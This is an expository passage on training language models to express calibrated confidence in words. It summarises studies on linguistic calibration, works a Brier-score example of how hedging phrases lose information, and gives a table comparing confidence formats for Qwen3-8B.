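Researchers have also trained models to change how they express confidence in words. According to Damani and colleagues, Mielke and colleagues (2022) used a separate component to estimate the model's chance of being right, and trained the model to fit its response to that estimate. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model according to how confident a listener thought it was.

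Band, Li, Ma and Hashimoto (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, extended this to whole paragraphs. They call a model linguistically calibrated if its text lets readers make calibrated predictions about related questions, so they test the reader's probabilities rather than the model's. To train Llama 2 7B, they first sampled several paragraphs on the same subject and had a language model merge them into one, with statements of confidence that reflected how often each claim appeared. In the second stage, another model acted as the reader, using a paragraph to give probabilities for the answers to a related question. Llama received a higher reward when the reader gave the right answer a higher probability.

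The trained model was about as accurate as versions trained only to be factual, but better calibrated, and the gain carried over to scientific and biomedical questions and to biographies. Scoring the reader suits long answers because a reader's question may depend on several claims. If a conclusion needs three independent claims that are each 80% likely, it has a 51% chance of being right, and readers couldn't tell that from a single "probably" at the top of the paragraph.

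However, the training used a model as the reader, and models don't interpret hedges exactly as people do. Band and colleagues partly avoided this problem by also letting their model write numbers, as in "I estimate a 30% chance".

Wording loses information in two places: the model uses one phrase for answers with different chances of being right, and readers take different probabilities from the same phrase. If r is a reader's interpretation and p the true chance, and the two vary independently among the answers with that phrase, then

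average of (r − p)² = variance of p + variance of r + (average r − average p)²

Suppose a model writes "If I recall correctly, it might have been" for 100 answers with a 45% chance of being right and 100 with a 65% chance. The average is 55%, which is also the average of the five ratings that Tao and colleagues report for the phrase, so the last term is zero and the phrase is calibrated. But the variance of p (0.01) and the variance of the ratings (0.005) raise the Brier score from 0.2375 with the exact percentages to 0.2525 with the phrase. That is slightly worse than the 0.25 readers would get by assuming 50% every time.

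Showing users only the phrase instead of the percentages also makes their checking less effective. With time for 100 checks, a user who sees the percentages could find 55 errors, while one who sees only the phrase would find 45 on average, even if all readers understood the phrase in the same way.

Wang and colleagues measured part of this loss. They trained Qwen3-8B to express confidence in four formats, first using their preparation and then the reward with the Brier penalty.

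| Format | ECE, mathematics | AUROC | ECE, other subjects | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, medium or high | 0.159 | 0.80 | 0.203 | 0.68 |
| Whole numbers from 0 to 9 | 0.141 | 0.84 | 0.167 | 0.69 |
| Percentages in steps of 5 | 0.121 | 0.86 | 0.193 | 0.71 |
| Percentages in steps of 1 | 0.086 | 0.86 | 0.182 | 0.71 |

A scale of three labels separated right answers from wrong ones less well than any of the number scales, but steps of one percentage point did no better than steps of five. A model might therefore need far fewer than a hundred levels to show users which answers to doubt. Without the preparation, however, labels were better calibrated than percentages on other subjects, with an ECE of 0.241 compared with 0.328.

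The labels in this experiment were fixed tags that a program converted to numbers, so the figures include only the loss from having few levels. Hedges in a sentence add a second loss because readers interpret the same phrase differently. A model could reduce both losses by printing the percentage next to the phrase, as in "probably (about 70%)". This helped readers of the climate reports that Dhami and Mandel discuss, but some still misread the phrases.
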